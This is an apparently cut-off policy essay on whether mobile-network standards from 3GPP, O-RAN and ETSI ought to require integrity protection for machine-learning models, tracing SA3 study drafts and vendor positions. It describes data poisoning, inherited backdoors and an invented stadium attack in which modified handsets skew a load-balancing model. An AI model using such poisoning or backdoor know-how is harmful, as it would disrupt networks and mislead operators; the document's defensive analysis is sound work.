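# Should technical standards require machine-learning model integrity, or leave it to implementers?

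## What model integrity is, and what makes a requirement normative

A machine-learning model has integrity if nobody has corrupted its file or what it learned. Mobile networks and other regulated infrastructure now rely on such models for routine decisions, which raises the question of who should be responsible for protecting them. A standards body can write binding requirements, or it can leave the matter to implementation, which means that each company that builds or runs a network chooses its own countermeasures (techniques that prevent, detect or limit an attack on a model). The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the standards for mobile networks. A draft of its *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022) left countermeasures to implementation in a single sentence, whereas a European Standard of December 2025 sets binding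 provisions for AI security in general.

Load balancing is one example. A mobile network is divided into cells, and when one fills up, the network can move some of its phones to a neighbouring cell. When traffic changes fast, decisions based on current and past load can send phones back and forth between cells, or into a cell that new traffic is about to overload. ZTE's *TP to 37.817 on AI/ML based load balancing* (2022), a proposal to 3GPP from the Chinese equipment maker, describes how a model could predict the load instead. The base station requests measurements from phones, which report their speed and position and the signal strength and quality of their own and neighbouring cells. The base station passes these reports to the operator's management system, which trains a model on them and installs it in the base station. The model then predicts the load from fresh reports, and the base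 station moves phones to the cell the model selects. Afterwards the base stations on both sides of the move send back results, such as throughput, delay and lost radio links.

Because anyone can own a phone, an attacker could supply some of the data used to train a network's model. Suppose an attacker runs a few dozen modified handsets near a stadium and has them repeatedly report excellent reception from a small neighbouring cell. If those reports carry enough weight in training, the model may learn that the small cell is a good destination and, on the night of a match, steer the crowd's phones into a cell that cannot carry them. This example is invented, but a 3GPP draft considers the same route. It says that adversaries may control some of the data sources, and that the results could include outages, denial of service and poor performance. The draft also gives reasons to think the attack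 would be difficult. The attacker would not know which algorithm the network uses and might be unable to tell how well the attack was working, though perhaps neither would matter to someone who only wants disruption.

### File integrity and behavioural integrity

The stadium attack does not alter the model's file, so "integrity" has to cover two things. File integrity means that the model file is the one its developer released, unchanged. Behavioural integrity means that the model behaves as its developer intended, with no effects planted through the training data, the training code or a pre-trained component.

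Engineers have long known how to check whether a file has changed. The developer computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. The recipient recomputes the hash and compares. This check would not detect the poisoning of the stadium model, because the false reports corrupted the model during training, before there was a finished file to sign. The developer signed weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output) that were already poisoned, so the hash matches at delivery, at installation and at every later inspection. The check correctly confirms that this is the file the developer released, but it doesn't test what the model learned from the phones.

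A model can also fail a file-integrity check when nobody has attacked it. ZTE's proposal lets a base station keep training the model it received, which changes the weights, so their fingerprint no longer matches that of the released version. A rule on file integrity would have to specify which version counts as the release.

Data poisoning is the insertion or alteration of training data to change what a model does. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), a report from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), it can be very hard to detect because training sets are typically very large and often come from many scattered sources. Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained component that a developer then builds into a new model. However, ETSI uses the term for replacing the whole deployed model, which is closer to ordinary file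 tampering and should be caught by a file check.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attacker has to plant the pattern during training and supply the trigger during use. For a load-balancing model, the trigger might be a rare combination of reported speed and position. Backdoors can come from poisoned data, but also from other models. Developers often save effort by training a "student" model from an existing "teacher", and ETSI points out that the student can inherit the teacher's backdoors. A developer could therefore verify the teacher's file on arrival, train on clean data, sign the result and still ship a backdoor. Ordinary performance tests may miss the problem too, because an attacker who tampers with the learning algorithm can cause errors on chosen inputs while results on the customer's test set stay correct.

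In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to fool a model that is working normally. This breaches neither file integrity nor behavioural integrity, because the model remains exactly as its developer made it. ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) nevertheless lists evasion alongside poisoning as a way to violate integrity, in a set of terms taken from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

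If a provision said only that "the supplier shall protect the integrity of the model", a reader concerned about poisoning would assume it covered poisoning, but a vendor could comply by signing the model file.

### How a standard binds

Standards mark their obligations with particular verbs, which 3GPP defines in the same list at the front of its documents. In the invented sentence "The base station ... verify the signature of a model before loading it", the missing verb would determine whether a product that never performs the check complies with the standard.

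| Verb | Meaning in 3GPP documents | Position of the vendor that skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| shall | mandatory requirement | cannot claim conformity |
| should | recommendation | can claim conformity, against advice |
| may | permission | can claim conformity |
| can | statement that something is possible | can claim conformity |

3GPP avoids "must", and ETSI bans it from its own documents except in direct quotation. A plain verb in the indicative states a fact and imposes no requirement. For example, TS 38.300, 3GPP's overall description of the 5G radio network, includes a sentence stating that a model "needs to be trained, validated and tested before deployment". Under 3GPP's own definitions this is a statement of fact, although it looks like a requirement.

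TS 28.105, the 3GPP specification for managing machine learning in 5G networks, contains a recommendation that comes closer to the subject of poisoning. The version ETSI published in October 2025 says that a training function should attempt to identify errors in its input data, and that the model's user should be told if the training data was faulty. The errors it describes are imprecise measurements, missing values and late records. It does not mention deliberately falsified data. Because the verb is "should", a product that doesn't attempt to identify errors can still conform.

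Normative text sets the conditions for claiming conformity, while informative text explains or guides without creating a duty. A document often contains both. TS 28.105, for example, has a normative annex that defines its software interface and an informative annex with the source code for its diagrams. A vendor claiming conformity must follow the interface definition but can ignore the diagram source code.

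Whether a requirement is normative depends as much on the type of document as on the verb. 3GPP reserves "shall" for normative provisions, so the word can appear in a Technical Specification but not in a Technical Report. This difference follows the order of work described in *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025), in which a study item examines whether a new feature is feasible and a work item then produces the specification. The 2022 security study is a Technical Report, so it could not oblige anyone to protect a model. It could propose "potential security requirements" for a later specification to adopt, but the November 2022 draft proposed none on data poisoning. 3GPP placed the report under change control, the status it gives to approved documents, in June 2023.

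Even a "shall" requirement binds only those who claim to conform to the standard. The standard is voluntary until something outside it creates a duty, such as an operator's purchase contract, a certification scheme that tests products against it, or a law that refers to it. In the EU, the European Commission can request a harmonised standard and cite it in the Official Journal. Companies that follow the cited standard are presumed to comply with the law it supports. Commercial pressure can also push companies to follow interface specifications, because a base station that departs from them may not connect to other makers' equipment. That pressure is much weaker for model integrity, because equipment running a poisoned model can still exchange well-formed messages.

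### The organisations involved

3GPP is a partnership of seven standards organisations from Europe, North America, China, India, Japan and South Korea. Its working group SA3 deals with security and privacy and was responsible for the 2022 study. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body of operators and vendors, specifies open interfaces so that operators can combine radio equipment and software from different suppliers. ETSI, one of 3GPP's seven partners, republishes 3GPP specifications under its own numbers and has a technical committee on securing AI. CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, and CEN, which covers most other industries, often work jointly as CEN-CENELEC and are preparing standards to support the EU's AI Act.

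Vendors supply network equipment or models, and operators run the networks. Test laboratories check products against written requirements. Regulators supervise companies under the law and can give a standard legal weight that its authors cannot.

### Where models sit in a mobile network

A 5G network has a core, which manages subscribers and their connections, and a radio access network made up of base stations. In the core, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) collects data from other parts of the network and supplies statistics and predictions. 3GPP's survey of AI work across its groups (2025) gives the official definitions of the NWDAF's two parts. The Model Training Logical Function (MTLF) trains models and provides them to other functions. The Analytics Logical Function (AnLF) runs a trained model on new data (inference) and delivers the resulting analytics. An NWDAF can contain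 one or both. Model files from the MTLF can be stored in the Analytics Data Repository Function (ADRF), and 3GPP's architecture specification allows other functions to retrieve them from there.

File integrity is at risk whenever a model is moved between these functions or is held in the store. Behavioural integrity depends on the earlier training, which can use many kinds of data. For models under network management, TS 28.105 lists performance measurements, connection traces, reports on users' quality of experience, alarms, management data from systems outside 3GPP's standards, and any other data that can be used for training.

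In federated learning, several parties train a shared model by exchanging intermediate results while keeping their raw data private. Taksande and colleagues describe how 3GPP's Release 19 lets the NWDAF train this way with outside applications, including ones the operator does not host. Transport Layer Security, which also encrypts web traffic, protects the exchanged results from tampering in transit, but it cannot detect whether a participant trained on poisoned data. ETSI regards this as an inherent vulnerability of federated learning, because an attacker who controls one party's data can influence the whole model.

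3GPP lists energy saving, load balancing and the handling of moving phones among the uses of machine learning in the radio access network. Either the management system trains the model and the base station runs it, as in the load-balancing case above, or the base station does both. When training and inference share a base station, TS 28.105 allows the deployment step to be skipped. There is then no delivery at which to check a signature, though someone could still alter the stored file.

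Models may also be sent to phones. ETSI notes that if the operator sends them over the signalling channel, the network's existing security protects their confidentiality and integrity over the air. However, a large model can leave too little room for the signalling that the channel is meant to carry.

O-RAN adds two controllers to the radio access network. The non-real-time controller works on timescales of a second or more and runs applications called rApps, while the near-real-time controller reacts within a second and runs xApps. One rApp in ETSI's TS 104 226 trains a model on days, weeks or months of performance data, predicts demand on each network slice (a virtual network that shares the physical one) by time and place, and reallocates capacity to match. O-RAN Alliance's *Data Privacy Preserving Techniques for O-RAN* (2025) treats the trustworthiness of data and models, in training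 and in inference, as a critical security consideration. The open design makes trustworthiness harder to establish because an rApp can come from a different company than the base stations it steers. The operator may then depend on a model whose training neither it nor its equipment vendor has seen.

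## What mobile network standards have specified and what they have left out

3GPP's members discussed corrupted data before the organization opened a study on it. In November 2020, the equipment maker Nokia proposed it as a new topic to SA3, 3GPP's security group, in *Key issue on processing of tampered data*. Nokia observed that 5G was increasingly using machine learning, in two central analytics systems and in scattered uses such as making the radio network more efficient. In February 2022, Ericsson, another equipment maker, proposed a discussion of the radio network in particular in *Security aspects of AI/ML for the radio access network*. That June, 3GPP opened the study that became Technical Report 33.877, with an Ericsson delegate as rapporteur, the person who edits the text.

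### Poisoning in the radio network, 2022 to 2023

A 3GPP study divides its subject into key issues. For each issue, the group describes the problem and lists the threats and potential requirements. It then collects solutions from member companies, evaluates them and draws conclusions.

The key issue on poisoning began as a proposal for the October meeting, Ericsson's *New Key issue on the robustness of the RAN AI/ML framework* (2022). Ericsson accepted that an attacker could affect the network, because phones and base stations supply the data that trains the models, which then influence how the network behaves. It wrote that 3GPP's chosen uses of machine learning in the radio network gave an attacker a potential "control knob" over a network's energy consumption, load distribution and handovers.

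Ericsson nevertheless entered "N/A" under potential requirements. It explained in a note that countermeasures are left to the implementation because the effect of poisoning depends on the algorithm, and one use may have several algorithms.

Ericsson's covering explanation was more tentative than the note. In it, the company wrote that countermeasures were "potentially" left to the implementation, that the impact of an attacker who does not know the algorithm still needed study, and that the radio group had not finished specifying the framework. Ericsson included none of these reservations in the text it proposed for the report.

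In its draft of November 2022, SA3 assumed a somewhat better-informed attacker than Ericsson had, but it kept the threats, the "N/A" for the requirement and the note word for word. Ericsson had assumed a black-box attacker, who has no knowledge of which uses of machine learning the network supports. The revision marks in 3GPP's November file show that SA3 changed "black" to "grey" and allowed that the attacker may have some knowledge of those uses. SA3 did not change the next sentence, which says that the attacker has no knowledge of the specific use or algorithm.

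The draft also records that 3GPP limited its own work to standardising the data that goes into a model, the predictions that come out and the feedback on those predictions, leaving the model and the algorithm out of scope.

Nokia returned to the subject at SA3's Berlin meeting in May 2023, submitting a paper on the effects of black-box poisoning, an update of the key issue and a solution (3GPP, 2023). SA3 "noted" all three, which in 3GPP's usage means it acknowledged them without adopting them. It also noted Ericsson's proposed conclusion on poisoning and papers from both companies on user privacy. The only conclusion it approved for the study concerned a third key issue, which was not in the November draft. The meeting record contains no comments on any of these papers, so it isn't clear who opposed what.

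SA3 then prepared to send the report to its parent group for approval. The draft cover sheet, 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2023), lists "None" under both "Outstanding Issues" and "Contentious Issues". That is a little surprising because the same meeting had turned down two vendors' papers on poisoning, though it may only mean that nobody wanted to delay the report.

The note on countermeasures is best cited as SA3's position in November 2022, because the group wrote further drafts in January and May 2023 before 3GPP approved the report that June.

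### Who may obtain a model from the core network

SA3 made more progress at the Berlin meeting on who may obtain a trained model. Ericsson, Nokia and Intel drafted a conclusion, and the group approved it after merging in proposals from China Telecom and Huawei. The conclusion became part of 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (TR 33.738, 2023), which covers the core network.

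The study started from a weakness in access control. A function in the 5G core needs permission to use another function's services, but that permission covers a whole service or operation. A function allowed to request models from the ADRF, the core's store for model files, could therefore request any model in it. SA3 also judged that the ADRF could not be "fully trusted", because models stored there would be exposed.

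The approved conclusions describe a longer chain of checks. Suppose an operator buys its training function, analytics function and model store from three different vendors, and the analytics function needs a model that predicts congestion.

1. **Registration.** Both functions register with the Network Repository Function, the core's directory. The training function supplies an "interoperability indicator" for each type of analytics, which allows the directory to grant or refuse access by vendor. The analytics function registers as a client under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for access tokens, and gives its vendor's identity.
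2. **Token.** The analytics function asks the directory for a token and names the type of analytics it wants. The directory compares the two registrations and, if they allow it, issues a token that carries the name of that type.
3. **Choice of model.** The training function decides whether this requester may have the particular model it has selected. The directory's check goes no further than the type of analytics.
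4. **Storage.** The model is stored in encrypted form, because the training function and the store come from different vendors. The conclusions make an exception only where both belong to the same system, the same vendor and the same operator security domain.
5. **Retrieval.** The store releases the model if the training function's decision permits it.

SA3 left the delivery procedure to SA2, the group responsible for network architecture. The conclusions also don't explain how the analytics function gets the key to decrypt the model.

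More importantly, SA3 left the trust model open. The operator and the suppliers of the three functions are to decide during implementation which of them trust one another. This makes the conclusion on storage hard to interpret. In one sentence, the model "is stored in encrypted format" outside the exception, and in the next, the trust model "can" require encryption. 3GPP does not use "is" or "can" to express requirements, so neither sentence would oblige a vendor to encrypt anything, even in a specification.

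### Theft of a model and tampering with it

All these checks mainly address theft. SA3 listed two threats to stored models: a function might retrieve a model without authorization, or a compromised store might expose algorithms and sensitive data to outsiders. The reasons given for encryption are also commercial. According to one proposal, a competitor could clone an unencrypted model, and according to another, the differences between vendors' models are a confidential asset. SA3 did not list the threat that someone might alter or replace a stored model.

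Elsewhere in the same study, SA3 did warn that data and analytics exchanged between two operators when a customer is roaming might be modified without integrity protection. It wrote a potential requirement for "confidentiality, integrity, and replay protection" and concluded that the existing security between operators' networks would meet it. The corresponding requirement for models is only that they "shall be protected" between the function that produces or stores them and the function that uses them. A vendor could read this as requiring protection against tampering, or only against disclosure.

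SA3 used "shall" in most of the study's potential requirements, even though 3GPP has a rule against using the word in Technical Reports.

Member companies put forward nine solutions for storing and sharing models, and some of them did include protection against tampering. The table compares five.

| Proposed solution | Protection of the model file | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reuse existing permissions | none, only control over who may request models | permission for one particular model |
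| 2. One-time credentials | an encryption key and an integrity key, with a hash or authentication code among the options for the model's metadata | renewal and revocation of keys |
| 3. Token for a named model | none, but the store checks the requester again at download | alignment with SA2's procedures |
| 4. Keys from the training function | an encryption key and an integrity key for each model, valid for a limited time | end-to-end protection of the keys if a proxy relays them |
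| 10. One-time download addresses | encryption and an integrity check | both operations, labelled "out of 3GPP scope" |

Solution 4 shows how a 3GPP document could have specified a file-integrity mechanism. The training function generates two keys for a model, uses them to protect the file and sends the protected file to the store. An analytics function fetches the file from the store, then requests the keys from the training function. It can use the integrity key to detect whether anyone has changed the file. When the keys expire, the store deletes the file and the training function deletes the keys. Because the store never holds the keys, a compromised store could neither read the model nor alter it undetected.

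The companies behind other proposals instead wanted 3GPP to standardise who gets the model and leave the protection of the file to vendors. Three of the study's diagrams for these proposals, like the one for solution 10, mark the encryption and decryption of the model as "NOT to be specified by 3GPP".

The approved conclusions call for encrypted storage but do not mention an integrity key, a hash or a signature. Many modern encryption methods also reveal tampering, but a vendor could pick one that does not and still satisfy the conclusions as written.

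### Who may take part in training

SA3 came closest to addressing behavioural integrity in the part of the study on federated learning. It warned that a participant that joins without authorisation might affect the shared model "negatively". It also considered the reverse case, in which a training function is drawn into an unauthorised group, wastes its resources and reveals information about its training data.

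The remedy was again a token: the function that leads the training asks the directory for permission to include another function, and the directory checks this for each type of analytics. The participant doesn't need separate approval because it can take part only if the leader selects it. This keeps unauthorised functions out of the training, but the study's conclusions on federated learning include no check on the data or on the updates that authorised participants send.

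Another part of the study might have helped to detect a corrupted model by its effects. SA3 considered whether the network should detect functions that behave abnormally, for example because their internal data is corrupted. It acknowledged that trust in such a function "becomes invalid", even if the function has passed authentication. The potential requirement used "should", and a note left the choice of detection algorithm to the implementation.

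At the Berlin meeting, Nokia and Lenovo proposed one conclusion and China Mobile proposed another. SA3 adopted neither and instead approved a revised text from Huawei, and the published study states that 3GPP will pursue no normative work on the matter. A delegate remarked that the group had never really agreed on the key issue and had failed to reach consensus on it since the previous release. SA3 also objected in its evaluation that the proposed solution came without evidence of its precision or its rates of false positives and false negatives, so an administrator might act on a false alarm.

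The study also leaves many other things to implementation. The methods for anonymising data shared with other operators are "subject to the implementation", and the operator decides the logic for recognising malicious phones. The note on poisoning was therefore consistent with how SA3 generally treated algorithms. However, SA3 specified nothing around the poisoned model, whereas for detecting cyberattacks it set out which data the network could collect and what an alert could contain.

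### From a study to a specification

The core network study's conclusions would most naturally become requirements in TS 33.501, the 5G security specification, whose token procedures the study builds on. SA3 had even put off one detail of the model-sharing scheme until it wrote the specification, namely whether the directory should also consider the interoperability indicator of the function requesting a model.

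A study's conclusions can fail to reach a specification, as happened at the Berlin meeting. The Chinese phone maker OPPO proposed adding text to a specification on how outside applications obtain information from the core network to support machine learning. OPPO argued that the study's conclusions had to be recorded somewhere. 3GPP's support staff replied that it was "dangerous" to base changes on study conclusions, and that the proposal looked more like a new feature than a correction. Qualcomm wanted the text to stay in the study. Apple objected that other documents cannot refer to a Technical Report, which was the reason for moving the text. SA3 did not pursue the proposal.

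Proposals on data access were more successful in the same week. SA3 agreed two change requests from Nokia on authorising functions that fetch data through the core's data collection coordinator. The requests incorporated versions from Ericsson. As with model sharing, the companies could agree on who should have access.

### Later releases and 6G

For Release 19, 3GPP produced a further study, *Study on security aspects of Core Network Enhanced Support for AIML* (2024), or TR 33.784, first drafted in April 2024. In 2025, work turned to how networks gather data from phones. The first key issue in a draft report from August 2025 (3GPP, 2025) is the security of a phone's connection to the data collection function. A secure connection would not stop the modified handsets in the stadium example, because they send their false measurements over their own connections.

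For its November 2025 meeting, SA3 also received three documents on whether users must consent before their phones supply data for training models in the network. Ericsson and the operators Verizon, Telecom Italia and Vodafone wrote a discussion paper and a draft reply to another group, and the Chinese company CATT drafted a separate reply. The meeting record, 3GPP (2025), lists all three documents as noted. Consent determines whose data enters the training set, but it would presumably not exclude a malicious subscriber, who would be willing to give it.

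The question of scope came up again in the 6G security study, TR 33.801-01. In October 2025, Huawei, its chip subsidiary HiSilicon and Lenovo proposed a note that would have placed the "design and security of AI/ML algorithms" outside 3GPP's scope. The 2022 note applied to one study of the radio network and left countermeasures against poisoning to the implementation. The new note would have gone further, because it could have excluded the security of algorithms from the whole 6G study.

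A merged proposal from February 2026, whose supporters include Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei, omits the note and ties the scope to 6G AI mechanisms. Huawei's support suggests that it did not consider the exclusion essential. However, omitting the exclusion does not commit anyone to writing requirements, and "mechanisms" could mean only the procedures for moving data and models between functions, as in the 5G study. Both texts are company proposals and set no requirements for models.

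### Signed applications in O-RAN

The O-RAN Alliance has binding rules that relate to file integrity. Its security update (O-RAN Alliance, 2025) requires vendors to sign each application that runs on O-RAN controllers, and requires the operator's management system, known as Service Management and Orchestration, to validate the signature. Other requirements cover the secure deletion of sensitive data and the secure decommissioning of applications.

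These requirements apply to applications and do not address models separately. If a vendor ships a trained model inside an rApp's signed package, the signature should protect the model along with the code. If the rApp trains its model after installation, as the slice-management rApp described earlier does with the operator's performance data, the signature covers the training code but not the weights, which did not exist when the vendor signed the package. The signature also would not cover a model that the application downloads separately.

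Another mandatory requirement is that implementations of network protocols handle unexpected inputs "without functional compromise". This addresses malformed or out-of-place messages that might crash a product. A false measurement in a correctly formed report is not unexpected in that sense, so the software would accept it like any other, and the requirement would not prevent this kind of poisoning.

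The O-RAN Alliance recognises threats to machine learning as a separate category, and the 2025 edition of its threat model has a clause on attacks against AI and machine-learning systems (O-RAN Alliance, 2025). Both the threat model and ETSI's 2025 document on AI security in telecoms are Technical Reports. An operator can use either to decide what to demand from a supplier, but neither binds the supplier by itself.

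## The case for leaving countermeasures to implementers

Companies that would leave countermeasures to implementers may still consider poisoning important. According to Nokia's *Protecting every carriage of the 6G train*, written after SA3's August 2025 meeting, 3GPP's members agree that AI security matters and are debating what to standardise and what to leave to implementation. The case for implementation has one central argument, which SA3 summarised in its November 2022 note, and several supporting ones.

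### The argument from algorithm dependence

Spelled out, the reasoning in 3GPP's draft runs as follows. SA3 didn't write down the fourth step, but the argument needs it.

1. The effect of data poisoning depends on the algorithm.
2. Several algorithms can serve a single use, such as load balancing.
3. 3GPP standardises none of these algorithms.
4. A common countermeasure needs a common object to act on.
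5. Therefore each implementer should choose its own countermeasures.

The effect does depend on the algorithm. Suppose 100 phones near the stadium each rate the reception of the small cell. Ninety honest phones rate it 40 out of 100, and ten modified handsets rate it 100. A model that learns the average puts the cell at 46, while one that learns the median puts it at 40, the same as without the attack. But if each modified handset sends ten ratings instead of one, the false ratings outnumber the honest ones by 100 to 90. The median then jumps to 100, while the average rises only to about 72. Real models are far more complicated, but with them too, a technique that protects one model against one attack may do little for another model, or may make things worse.

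3GPP standardises none of the algorithms, but it chose that scope itself. One of the study's stated aims was to examine how robust these uses of machine learning are against adversaries, which is hard to do without considering the model.

Some countermeasures act on the data before it reaches any model, which weakens the claim that a common countermeasure needs a common algorithm. If the network accepted only one rating per phone, the attacker's extra ratings would disappear, and the two models would return to 46 and 40. The same cap could be used with any algorithm, although the remaining damage would still depend on which one was chosen. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) lists "model-agnostic" mitigations against backdoors separately from those that change the model itself. This does not prove that the techniques work well, but it suggests that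 specialists don't regard every defence as tied to one algorithm.

A vendor could answer that the cap is a poor general rule, because a model that predicts where a phone will go next needs many reports from the same phone. A limit that protects load balancing might ruin such a model. This is a good reason not to impose one data filter on every use of machine learning, but a weaker reason not to specify one for load balancing alone.

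The argument therefore works against most method requirements, which name the technique, but not necessarily against outcome requirements, which fix a result and leave the technique open. For example, a standard could require that when 1% of the training reports are false, the predicted load of any cell stays within 10% of the prediction from clean data. A tester could check this whether the vendor used a neural network or decision trees. A defender of the 2022 note could reply that the right limit, and the false reports that would make a fair test, also vary with the use and the algorithm. That may be so, but SA3 gave no evidence for it in the note.

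Algorithm dependence matters even less for file integrity. Hashing software processes a file's bytes the same way whether they encode a neural network or a decision tree. The O-RAN Alliance already requires vendors to sign their applications, whatever algorithms they contain.

### Interoperability

3GPP writes standards largely so that a phone made by one company works with a base station made by another. On this view, it should specify what passes between products and leave their internal design to implementers. Huawei, HiSilicon and Lenovo took this position in their proposal for the 6G security study, *Adding Security area for AI/ML security* (3GPP, 2025). Asked whether SA3, 3GPP's security group, should study the "black box" of the model, they answered no and said their note limited the scope to interoperability.

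Nokia points out that the United States, China and the EU are regulating AI differently, while 3GPP has to produce a single global standard for 6G. The less 3GPP specifies about a model's internals, the fewer of those differences it has to resolve. Nokia nevertheless wants standards for AI security, which it calls the best guarantee of interoperability.

The obvious objection to this case is that models and training data do cross interfaces. In 2024, 3GPP handled a specification change proposed by Huawei, Nokia, Intel and others on "secured and authorized AI/ML model sharing". Phones' measurements also cross an interface, arguably a more important one. Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* describes a method in which engineers draw trust boundaries, assume that attackers act at them and place security controls there. A subscriber's phone would normally lie outside the network's boundary, so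 the method suggests placing a control where the phone's reports enter the network.

Supporters of a narrow scope can rightly reply that 3GPP can define the format of a measurement and protect it in transit, but cannot make a phone report truthfully. But 3GPP could still standardise information that helps the recipient judge what it has received, such as a record of where training data came from or a field for a model's signature. That information would cross an interface, so vendors would need a common format for it.

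SA3 also does security work that has little to do with interoperability. 3GPP's *Tdoc List* (2026) shows that SA3 approved text on vulnerability scanning for network products that run in software containers at its February 2026 meeting. A product with known vulnerabilities can still exchange messages. But members do object to proposals outside AI on these grounds. At the same meeting, Ericsson described a method for detecting compromised network nodes as "implementation-based", and SA3 did not adopt it.

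### What the attacker does not know

If attackers are as poorly informed as SA3 assumed in 2022, leaving algorithms unspecified has a security benefit, because attackers have to guess how they work. Someone who wanted the stadium's small cell to fail on a particular night would need to know how heavily the model weights each report, how often the operator retrains it and how old the training data is.

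Attackers can often succeed without knowing which algorithm the network uses. False data can mislead several algorithms, because each learns from the same false pattern. In the example above, the attacker who sent ten ratings from each handset shifted both the average and the median.

The attacker could also learn from the results. A phone records which cell is serving it, so the modified handsets could log where the network moves them. They could also detect when a nearby cell stops transmitting, which an energy-saving model can control. These signs would be noisy because ordinary changes in traffic have similar effects, but the attacker could repeat the experiment. *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks*, a 2024 Ericsson paper, warns that attackers could use AI tools to automate poisoning a system that manages phones' movement between cells.

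Secrecy is also weak protection because employees, contractors and suppliers know the design and could leak it. Cryptographers therefore assume that the enemy knows the algorithm and keep only the key secret. 3GPP does the same with its own encryption. According to the 3GPP record, SA3's chair decided in February 2026 to go ahead with changes that would make its new 256-bit algorithms public.

Despite these objections, an attacker who knows little still needs more handsets, more time or more luck, especially to produce one precise effect instead of general disruption. An operator can reasonably include this added difficulty in its risk estimate. But the difficulty doesn't determine who should choose the countermeasures, and if ignorance alone stopped attackers, implementers wouldn't need any countermeasures either.

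### The vendor's knowledge and speed

A vendor that built a model should know which inputs affect it most and what its normal errors look like. It can also revise a defence in a software update, whereas a change to a 3GPP specification needs agreement among competing companies. Fierce Network's *How does 6G keep up with AI?* puts the typical telecom development cycle at about ten years. Ericsson argues for tailoring defences to each use, because research on AI attacks and mitigations is still under way and risks vary between deployments.

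Advice on countermeasures is still unsettled. Ericsson, for example, lists federated learning among the model designs that are more robust against various attacks, while ETSI considers it inherently vulnerable to poisoning. Both may be right about different attacks. A standard that required or banned federated learning would probably have been a mistake.

Operators have made a related argument about timing. In November 2025, Orange called Huawei's proposal for an AI security area in the 6G study premature because the role of AI in 6G was not yet clear, and Vodafone agreed, according to 3GPP's meeting record. SA3 only noted the merged proposal that followed in February 2026, so the study still had no AI security area after that meeting.

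However, a vendor that knows its model may know little about the data. In ZTE's load-balancing design, the training data comes from the operator's own subscribers, and the vendor might never see it. Being able to act quickly also doesn't give a vendor a reason to act. If an operator cannot tell whether a product filters its training data, a vendor that skips the filtering can charge less and may suffer no loss until an attack succeeds. The usual reply, that operators are large, expert buyers who can demand evidence before they sign a contract, is probably true of the biggest operators, but a small operator with a few engineers might have to rely on what the vendor tells it.

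The argument about speed is also strongest against requiring detailed methods, because a filter can become obsolete in a year, but the aim of keeping false reports from controlling a model's predictions is unlikely to.

Ericsson warns that security measures chosen without a proper risk analysis can be "overengineered", adding cost and complexity without improving protection, which supports Orange's caution. But Ericsson also writes that the first release of 6G will set the foundation for years to come, and that a new generation allows improvements that backward compatibility would otherwise make difficult. If 3GPP leaves AI security out of the first release, some protections may be much harder to add later, particularly any that need new fields in messages.

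### One defence for every network

If a standard prescribed a defence, every attacker would know what to expect. Suppose it told vendors to discard any rating above 80. The ten modified handsets, sending one rating each, would report 80 instead of 100. Their ratings would pass the filter and raise the average from 40 to 44, compared with 46 without a filter, so the rule would remove only a third of the damage. The same trick would work on every network that followed the standard, whereas an attacker facing different private filters would have to test each one.

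Mobile networks are safer for sharing a small set of published encryption algorithms, but each subscriber has a different secret key, which knowing the algorithm doesn't reveal. A filter with a published threshold has no comparable secret, so the argument against standardising thresholds is convincing. The argument is weaker against a rule that fixes only the result, since vendors could meet it with different filters. Keeping defences private doesn't guarantee variety, because a large vendor may install the same one in dozens of networks.

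Vendors also worry about disclosing confidential designs. If a standard listed the acceptable defences, a vendor might have to reveal how its model works to prove that it complied. A test laboratory bound by a confidentiality agreement could reduce this problem, though the vendor would still have to trust the laboratory. Ericsson itself says that a model's internal processes must be open to inspection and that developers should document their work, but it does not say who should do the inspecting.

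### What vendors say they do

If standards leave countermeasures to implementers, model integrity depends largely on what implementers do. Ericsson has published more detail than most, but it has an interest in the matter because it sells network equipment, drafted the 2022 note on poisoning and would have to comply with any binding rule.

Ericsson's 2024 paper begins with a risk assessment that covers a model's whole life, from development to operation, and then turns to ordinary security controls. Only authorised people and systems should have access to data and models, and the company should prevent tampering and verify where both came from. The paper names two techniques against poisoning. Training data sanitisation removes suspect records before training, and distribution monitoring looks for changes in the overall pattern of the data. In the stadium example, sanitisation might remove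 repeated ratings from the same handset, and monitoring might flag a mediocre cell that suddenly received a run of excellent ratings. An attacker who raised the ratings slowly over several months would be harder to catch.

Ericsson also recommends testing with simulated attacks. It names two tools, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Counterfit, that can partly automate the search for weaknesses. It concedes that test results are hard to assess because AI systems do not always behave the same way and models change over time.

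A later paper, Ericsson's *Securing AI in mobile networks*, deals mainly with AI agents, which can make decisions and act in a network without waiting for a person. It passes on advice from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. OWASP advises companies to sign agents' prompts and tool definitions, keep an inventory of the components in an AI system (an AI bill of materials), and require human approval for high-impact actions. It also advises them to stop an agent's own output from returning automatically to its trusted memory, where an error could reinforce itself.

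Ericsson then describes its own service, which provides rApps from Amazon's cloud. The service encrypts data, keeps each operator's data separate, logs the agents' decisions and can require approval for riskier operations. These controls could limit the harm from a corrupted model and help investigators afterwards. But Ericsson's description includes no specific check for poisoned training data, although the same paper lists poisoning among the main attacks on AI.

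This guidance is sensible, and a vendor that followed it would be much safer than one that did nothing, but it gives operators little basis for holding a vendor to account. Ericsson presents the techniques against poisoning as "good security practices to consider", and it doesn't state how much false data a model should withstand or how quickly anyone should notice an attack. An operator therefore could not reject a product for failing to meet the guidance.

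Ericsson does not offer its guidance as a substitute for standards, either. In the 2024 paper it warns policymakers against slowing innovation through over-regulation, but it also asks for standardised secure protocols and frameworks for AI. In the later paper it expects 3GPP, the O-RAN Alliance and ETSI to specify AI security standards, and in its 6G paper it writes that SA3 will define them. The 2022 note therefore seems to be a judgement about one study, made when the radio group had not finished its own work, rather than a permanent principle, even for the company that drafted it.

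### Who has to act

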